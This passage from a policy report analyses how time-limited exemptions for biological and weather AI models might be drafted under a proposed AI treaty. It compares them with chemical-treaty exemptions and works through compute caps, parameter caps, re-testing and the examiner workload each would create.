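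| Rule | Longest period | Who applies | Who decides | If there is no decision | How routine renewal became |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, essential uses | Usually authorised year by year | Governments | Meeting of member countries | No new production or imports | Routine for inhalers for years, then ended |
| Montreal Protocol, critical uses | Usually authorised year by year | Governments | Meeting of member countries | No new production or imports | Routine for Canada, while the total fell by more than 99% |
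| Stockholm Convention | Five years, then up to five more | Governments | Conference of member countries | Exemption lapses | One country has applied, successfully |
| EU electronics rules | Five or seven years, renewable | Mostly companies | European Commission | Exemption continues if someone applied on time | Common, often with the same wording |

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Officials who renew a chemical exemption already know that the chemical is harmful. They ask whether anyone still needs it, and the applicant is well placed to answer. An AI authority would mainly ask whether a model has become dangerous, which the developer may not know. No developer can prove that a model lacks a capability under every possible use. A workable burden of proof would require the developer to show that the model passes a published test and to disclose any known changes. If the authority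 suspected a danger that the test did not cover, it would have to present its own evidence.

This arrangement requires the authority to have a test ready. If exemptions lapsed by default before a suitable test existed, every model in the field would lose its exemption for a reason unrelated to its abilities. The authority could reduce that risk by granting only short exemptions in the first years, with strict limits on release.

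Chemical exemptions also tend to become less necessary as companies find substitutes. Demand for scientific AI will probably grow, so applications probably won't decline as they did for methyl bromide. An AI authority could also have more than a thousand biological models to assess, whereas TEAP assessed one critical-use nomination in 2024.

The most serious difference is that people use up chemicals but can copy a model without limit. Even chemical stocks cause problems. TEAP thinks countries may hold about 1,000 tonnes of methyl bromide that they have no duty to report, so a fall in exemptions does not prove that users have switched to alternatives. According to EU Monitor, South Korea sought its extension partly because it still had stocks of the restricted foam. Inspectors can at least count tanks of foam and order their destruction, but they cannot do that with copies of a published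 model on private computers.

### Models that nobody can recall

If the exemption for an open-weight model expires, the authority can still stop the developer from training it further, hosting it or publishing new versions. It can also order large hosting sites to remove the model and forbid companies to sell services based on it. But people who have already downloaded the model can keep using and modifying it. A ban on use would mainly affect universities and companies that obey the law, because someone planning an attack would ignore it.

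Safeguards built into the model offer limited protection after release. Righetti and colleagues argue that coding agents are making it easier to remove these safeguards, even for people with no background in biology. They think the current risk from the model they studied is low, because other public models already perform better on some of the relevant tasks. They worry that a future, more capable model might rely on equally fragile safeguards.

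The test before release is the most valuable one for an open model, because refusal after release cannot keep the model out of circulation. Righetti and colleagues note that more than 100 researchers have endorsed such tests, although few developers carry them out. A pre-release test can include fine-tuning and current agents, but not techniques invented later. An examiner should therefore demand a wider safety margin for open release than for a hosted model that will be tested again in six months.

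Staged access lets examiners learn more about a model before its weights are published, which cannot be undone. A developer could first offer the model to verified researchers through its own servers, then to more users, and publish the weights only after the model had passed several tests. Until the weights were published, the authority could still shut off access if the exemption expired. Righetti and colleagues likewise favour trusted-access programmes, which check who users are, for the more powerful models with possible harmful uses.

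Under staged access, researchers who use a model only through a server may be unable to inspect its parameters, adapt it freely or repeat an experiment after the developer changes the version. A university may not be able to afford servers to run the model or staff to check users' identities. Staged access is also much less useful if another group publishes an equally capable model, or if agents can rebuild the model from its paper, as they did with two tools in the ReproBAIT study.

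If a model fails reassessment after its weights are public, the authority can still limit its successors. It could forbid the developer from publishing a better version or sharing the training data. This would be worthwhile if the next version would be much more dangerous than the one already public. But the limit would have to cover everyone under the authority's jurisdiction, because other groups often build on published models.

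Successors may also be cheap to build from scratch. Righetti and colleagues point out that three graduate students at MIT took four months to build Boltz-1, an open model as accurate as AlphaFold 3. They estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. But the protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion to collect, so a limit on successors would probably hold longer if it covered new hazardous data as well as training runs.

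Of these three measures, testing before release does most to prevent harm from an open model, and staged access better informs that testing. Limits on successors are a fallback. If a model stays on the developer's servers, regular expiry of the exemption can prevent much of the harm instead.

### Costs, pressure and transition periods

The shorter the interval between tests, the more examiners an authority needs. At SecureBio's pace, testing the 28 tools that RAND Europe and CLTR rated Red or Amber every six months would need three teams working all year, and testing them annually would need two. Testing all 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database every six months would need about 118 teams. Short intervals are realistic only for a small group of higher-risk models, and the rest would need automated checks or declarations instead.

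Expiring exemptions could also disrupt research. A doctoral student could lose access to a model halfway through a project, and a hospital might hesitate to start a long trial with a tool whose exemption lasts six months. Most university groups, unlike large companies, cannot employ people to handle renewals. An authority could reduce the burden by running the tests itself, charging small laboratories nothing, and using a short procedure for models that have not changed.

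Developers also need protection from official delays. If a developer applied on time with complete information, the authority could have one short extension, during which researchers could keep using the existing model but nobody could train it further or publish its weights. After that, the exemption would lapse. This would avoid open-ended extensions like the EU's, and a laboratory would not immediately lose its exemption because of the authority's backlog.

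Political pressure can undermine even a strict expiry rule. In 2023 the Stockholm Convention's members agreed to eliminate UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from ultraviolet light. Two years later they reopened the decision to add an exemption for sealants and adhesives in aircraft, the first time they had done so, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). Many delegates insisted that this must not set a precedent. IPEN, a campaign group, accused the members of giving in to the aerospace industry.

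Aviation may soon test the Montreal Protocol in the same way. Aircraft still use halon, a fire-suppressing gas that countries no longer produce, and recycled supplies will probably run out between 2031 and 2039, according to TEAP. The International Civil Aviation Organization has raised the possibility of an essential-use nomination for new production. The industry can argue that refusal would endanger passengers or ground aircraft. An AI developer could make a similar argument once hospitals relied on its model. A refusal would be easier to sustain if users had to keep a fallback system and developers had to plan for expiry.

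If the MIRI draft's veto over carve-outs also applied to renewals, and exemptions lapsed by default, the United States and China could each end the other's medical projects for reasons unrelated to safety. Publishing test results and requiring a country to explain its veto would make such a veto harder to justify, but would not prevent it.

A transition period after refusal should depend on why the exemption ended. If the developer merely missed a deadline, a few months to complete the test would do little harm, provided that training and publication stopped. If the model failed because it had gained broad general abilities, a hospital might keep using a restricted version while it found a replacement. If the test found a dangerous capability, public access should stop at once, with exceptions only for verified users whose work could not safely be interrupted. The EU gives electronics manufacturers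 a transition period of 12 to 18 months, which lets them redesign products whose hazards officials already understand. Officials have no comparable reason to wait when a model has just failed a test for dangerous capability.

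## A model clause applied to real systems

The four clauses below are illustrations, not recommended text. Each assumes that a law already prohibits or limits large AI models and that an authority administers it. The "listed fields" would include biology, medicine and weather forecasting.

| Illustration | Text |
|---|---|
| Compute clause | A model trained for a listed field is exempt if its cumulative training compute does not exceed 10^25 FLOP. |
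| Parameter clause | A model trained for a listed field is exempt if it has no more than 50 billion parameters in total. |
| Re-test clause | A model trained for a listed field is exempt for 12 months. The Authority renews the exemption for 12 months at a time if the model passes a test for general capability and a test for dangerous capability. |
| Combined clause | A model trained for a listed field is exempt if its cumulative training compute does not exceed 10^25 FLOP. It must pass both tests before release and every 12 months afterwards if (a) its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^24 FLOP, (b) anyone used data listed in Annex 1 to train it or a model it derives from, or (c) its developer designed it to perform a function listed in Annex 2, or published results show that it can. The exemption lapses if the model has not passed a required test by the due date. |

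Annex 2 would list two kinds of function: predicting or designing changes that make a pathogen more dangerous, and generating human language or computer code.

### What a lawyer or developer would dispute

All four clauses begin with "trained for a listed field". A company could use this wording to claim that a general chatbot it had fine-tuned on medical records was trained for medicine. A regulator would reply that the phrase covers all of the training, including the first stage on web pages. "Trained only for" would strengthen the regulator's case, but it might exclude a protein model that had also learned from scientific papers. These illustrations keep the loose wording to show how well the other conditions make up for it.

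The word "cumulative" in the compute clause prevents a developer from staying under the cap by splitting training into separate runs. Evo 2, the DNA model from Arc Institute and its partners, was trained in stages. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes training the 40-billion-parameter version on 6.6 trillion tokens in short sequences, then 1.1 trillion in longer ones, then the rest of its 9.3 trillion in sequences of up to a million DNA letters. The first stage took about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the whole process 2.25 × 10^24. If a law limited each "training run" to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the developers could argue that no single run had exceeded the limit.

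The arithmetic is also open to challenge. Brixi and colleagues multiplied parameters by tokens by six, although Evo 2 is not a transformer, and did not adjust for numerical precision or sequence length. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, puts the multiplier for language models between 5 and 8. For Evo 2 that range gives 1.9 to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so the choice of multiplier would matter only if the cap fell between those figures. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts either the raw operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a scientific model trained in 32-bit arithmetic would probably reach a limit after fewer operations than a language model trained in 16-bit.

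The parameter clause depends on the words "in total". DeepSeek V3, a general language model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. Without those words, its developer could count only the 37 billion and claim that the model is under the cap.

The re-test clause is the most open to dispute because it does not define either capability or set a failing score. It also requires no test for the first 12 months of the exemption.

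The main disputes over the combined clause would be about its annexes. Despite the filter on viruses, Evo 2's training data included bacteria, some of which cause disease. An annex listing "pathogen genomes" would therefore cover Evo 2, but one listing "viruses that infect people" would not. Drafters could base the list on the Biosecurity Data Levels.

"Published results show that it can" is just as open to dispute. Brixi and colleagues found no correlation between Evo 2's scores and the measured fitness of viral proteins, and when they tried to generate such proteins with the model, the output was effectively random. Wei and colleagues later found some relevant ability with a linear probe, so each side in a dispute would have a study to cite. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* notes that people can use the larger ESM3 models only through the developer's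 servers, so the clause also needs to define whether such access counts as "release".

### Six systems under the four clauses

ESM3's compute figures come from its developers' supplement. Evo 2, the largest biological training run with a known compute total, used about twice as much as the largest ESM3 model. The cap of 10^25 FLOP is only 4.4 times Evo 2's total, so if the largest runs grew 3.7-fold a year, one would reach the cap in about 14 months.

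The weather model is AERIS, from Argonne National Laboratory. Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues (2025) report in *AERIS* that the 40-billion-parameter version ran at 10.21 × 10^18 operations per second on a supercomputer and would need about 15 hours for full training. Those figures give 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a projection from a speed test. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) reports a completed training run for a weather model with 1.24 billion parameters, which used 2.25 × 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of Evo 2's total.

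The other two cases are hypothetical. One is a 650-million-parameter ESM2 model that has been fine-tuned on pathogen data and would fail a competent test for dangerous capability. If the base model processed as many tokens as the 3-billion-parameter ESM2, training it took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, and fine-tuning would add little. Starting from the largest ESM2 would not change the result much. NVIDIA's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design* says that ESM3 used roughly 25 times as much compute as ESM2, which implies about 4 × 10^22 FLOP for the largest ESM2. The other case is DeepSeek V3 fine-tuned for biology.

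| System | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute clause | Parameter clause | Re-test clause | Combined clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, largest | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Keeps exemption | Loses it | Keeps it if it passes | Keeps it if it passes (size) |
| ESM3, open | 1.4 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps if it passes | Keeps without a test |
| Evo 2 | 40.3 billion | 2.25 × 10^24 | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps if it passes | Keeps if it passes (size) |
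| Small pathogen model | 650 million | About 4 × 10^21 | Keeps | Keeps | Loses after first test | Loses (data and function) |
| AERIS weather model | 40 billion | About 5.5 × 10^23 | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps after a test | Keeps without a test |
| DeepSeek V3 tuned for biology | 671 billion | At least 3.28 × 10^24 | Keeps | Loses | Loses after first test | Loses (size and function) |

The next table gives a separate judgment of these results for each risk, assuming that the tests are sound and that broad ability in language, code and planning counts as failing the test for general capability.

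| System | Is the result right for general capability? | Is it right for dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|
| ESM3, largest | Yes, except under the parameter clause | Yes under the two clauses that test it; unknown under the caps |
| ESM3, open | Yes under all four | Disputed under the caps and the combined clause; the re-test clause tests it too late |
| Evo 2 | Yes under all four | Yes under the combined clause; probably yes under the caps; the re-test clause tests it too late |
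| Small pathogen model | Yes under the caps; the other clauses remove it because of the other risk | No under the caps; yes under the combined clause; the re-test clause acts late |
| AERIS weather model | Yes under all four | Yes under all four |
| DeepSeek V3 tuned for biology | No under the compute clause; yes under the parameter and combined clauses; late under the re-test clause | Unknown under the compute clause, which requires no test; the others remove it, though the re-test clause does so late |

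### Harmless models that lose the exemption

The parameter clause is stricter on the largest ESM3 than on Evo 2, which used twice the compute. It also treats Evo 2 and AERIS alike, although Evo 2 used about four times as much compute as AERIS. Neither difference reflects a difference in hazard.

Two larger weather models would lose the exemption under the parameter clause, although forecasting the weather carries neither of the two risks. AERIS has an 80-billion-parameter version, and Hatanpää and colleagues mention another model, ORBIT, with 113 billion.

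The compute clause would restrict weather forecasters less. The performance of Subramanian and colleagues' 1.24-billion-parameter model showed signs of levelling off before it reached what they had projected. They think this may reflect limits in the amount and resolution of the data. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that, at a fixed compute budget, more training data helped more than a larger model. Forecasters therefore have little immediate need for a model near 10^25 FLOP, though finer data could change that.

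The re-test clause can also take the exemption away from harmless models. AERIS would pass any sensible test, but it would wait in the same queue as every biological model, and its exemption would lapse after 12 months if the authority had not re-tested it by then.

### Hazardous models that keep it

The small pathogen model is well below both caps. With a compute cap of 10^21 FLOP, it would lose its exemption, but so would every other system in the comparison and Subramanian and colleagues' weather model. With a cap of 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the open version of ESM3, which used slightly less compute than the pathogen model, would keep its exemption, but the other four systems would still lose theirs.

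Testing under the re-test clause would detect the hazard, but possibly a year after the developer had published the weights. That delay also matters for Evo 2, because its developers released the parameters, training code and data. The combined clause requires the test before release, and its data condition applies to whoever fine-tunes the model.

The open version of ESM3 is the hardest case for the combined clause, under which it needs no test. According to the model card, *esm3-sm-open-v1*, its developers filtered out viral data and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. An inspector would want to know which proteins from those organisms remained. *The Case for ESM3* judges that this version could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, including design and weaponisation, but calls that a subjective judgement. A cautious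 drafter could add protein design to Annex 2, but a large part of the field would then need testing.

### General models that claim it by label

DeepSeek V3 used about a third of the compute that the compute clause permits, so it would need only some biological fine-tuning to qualify. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 would not qualify, since Brixi and colleagues put its training compute at 3.64 × 10^25 FLOP. The parameter clause would exclude both of these general models but allow a general language model with 8 billion parameters. Only the re-test and combined clauses require a test of what such a model can do.

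Copies of a model might remain in use after it loses its exemption. Under the MIRI draft, anyone could train an existing model for up to another 10^23 FLOP, though they would need approval above 10^22. For DeepSeek V3, 10^23 FLOP is about 3% of the original training compute, which is enough for extensive fine-tuning. Scher and colleagues accept this because many such models are already public. An exemption clause can deny the developer permission for larger training runs, but other parts of the law have to cover the existing copies.

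Evo 2 can learn a pattern from examples in its input, without further training, and does so better than Qwen3 language models of similar size, according to *Evo 2*, Arc Institute's review of the model's first year. Researchers had assumed this ability came from properties of human language. The ability does not enable Evo 2 to plan or write software, so the exemption still looks right. But a test of general capability that used only English questions would miss it, so examiners should include tasks that use arbitrary symbols.

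### A tenfold lower cap

Lowering the compute cap changes several results, but not the one that matters most for biological misuse.

| Compute cap | Systems that lose the exemption | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | None of the six | Admits the general model and the pathogen model |
| 10^24 FLOP | ESM3 (largest), Evo 2, DeepSeek V3 tuned for biology | Stops the general model, along with two narrow biological models |
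| 10^23 FLOP | Also AERIS | Adds a harmless weather model |
| 10^22 FLOP | No others | Still admits the pathogen model |

ESM3 exceeds the 10^24 cap so narrowly that a different counting method could put it under the cap. Evo 2 stays above that cap at every multiplier in the range *Hugging Carbon* gives. A cap of 10^23 would also exclude a system outside the six, Biohub's largest ESMC model.

With a cap of 10^23 FLOP, a weather system's exemption can depend on what counts as a single model. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) estimates that training WeatherNext 2 took the equivalent of about 1,800 days on one H100 chip, divided among four separately trained models. At the chip's full speed, each model would have used at most 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP, so each would keep the exemption if counted separately. The four together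 could have used up to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so they might lose it if counted as one model.

Reducing the parameter cap from 50 billion to 5 billion would exclude Evo 2 and AERIS as well as ESM3 and DeepSeek V3. The five weather models that Yu and colleagues compared would all keep the exemption, because the largest has 1.3 billion parameters. A developer could shrink its model to stay under the cap. The Evo 2 code page describes a 20-billion-parameter version that performs as well as the 40-billion one, but a cap of 30 billion would exclude only the larger one.

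Changing the combined clause has milder effects than changing a cap, which can end a project if badly chosen. If drafters lowered the clause's size trigger from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, AERIS and the largest ESMC would need a test but would keep their exemptions if they passed. A badly chosen trigger wastes examiners' time.

### How many tests each clause would require

The 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database date from September 2024 onwards, and the newest ones it names came out in early 2026. If that span is about 18 months, developers release roughly 800 biological models a year. The true rate is probably higher, because Epoch AI left out 165 paywalled papers and knows little about models that companies use only in-house. The count also depends on which models are included. In 2025 Villalobos and Atanasov listed just over 360 in an earlier version of the database, which prioritised recent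 models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact.

Under the combined clause, a narrow Annex 1 might cover only data such as GISAID's influenza and coronavirus sequences. Of the 1,009 models whose training data Epoch AI could identify, 38 used GISAID, which suggests that about 45 in the whole database did. The 28 tools that RAND Europe and CLTR rated Red or Amber are a rough stand-in for those that meet the function trigger. Adding them and the two models above the size trigger brings the total to about 75.

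If Annex 1 covered any viral protein, it would also apply to most models trained on the protein database UniProt (93) or built on ESM2 (58). That would bring the total to about 220 models, minus any counted in more than one group.

The estimates below assume that new models keep appearing at the same rate, that developers renew every exemption, and that a team completes about 20 tests a year, which was SecureBio's pace with GPT-6.2 Astra.

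| Clause | Tests in year one | Tests in year three | Teams needed in year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute clause | None | None | None |
| Parameter clause | None | None | None |
| Re-test clause | About 1,200 | About 2,800 | About 140 |
| Combined clause, narrow Annex 1 | About 75 | About 175 | About 9 |
| Combined clause, broad Annex 1 | About 220 | About 510 | About 26 |

These figures cover biology alone and leave out models older than the database. The estimate for the function trigger is especially weak, since RAND Europe and CLTR rated only 57 tools. Even so, the combined clause with a narrow annex would need about a sixteenth as many tests as the re-test clause. Wording the annex broadly instead of narrowly could nearly triple the workload.

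The two caps still create paperwork. Epoch AI explains that compute is much harder to estimate for biological models than for language models because their designs vary widely. An authority could let small laboratories report an upper bound based on their hardware instead. Eight H100 chips running at full speed for 30 days cannot perform more than about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, so a laboratory could use a chip log to show that it was far below a cap of 10^25 FLOP. It would still have to declare the compute used to train any model it had built on. Parameters are easier to report, since software can count them in a finished model.

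### What a reviewer should check

1. Match each condition to a risk. If a clause contains only a cap, nothing in it addresses dangerous capability in a small model.
2. Apply the definition of the field to a chatbot fine-tuned on medical records. If the chatbot qualifies, the clause needs a separate condition on language and code.
3. Find out what the number covers. The text should settle how to treat training stages, parent models, attached components, parameters that a model uses only some of the time, and groups of models that work together.
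4. Compare the number with the largest useful models on the day of drafting, and calculate how soon normal growth would reach it.
5. Follow a fine-tuned copy. Anyone who adds sensitive data to an exempt model should need a new test, even if someone else developed the original.
6. Look for the date of the first test. For a model with open weights, it has to come before publication.
7. Ask whether the test can score a model that does not use language, and whether examiners will fine-tune the model before they score it.
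8. Read the default rule for a late decision, and check who may use, train or publish the model in the meantime.
9. Multiply the number of models covered by the tests each needs per year, then compare the result with the examiners the authority can hire.
10. Read the exemption together with the rest of the law. Under the MIRI draft, training above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, and the carve-out paragraph does not lift that rule. A developer with an exemption for a model like Evo 2 could still be unable to train it if the list did not include its unusual design.
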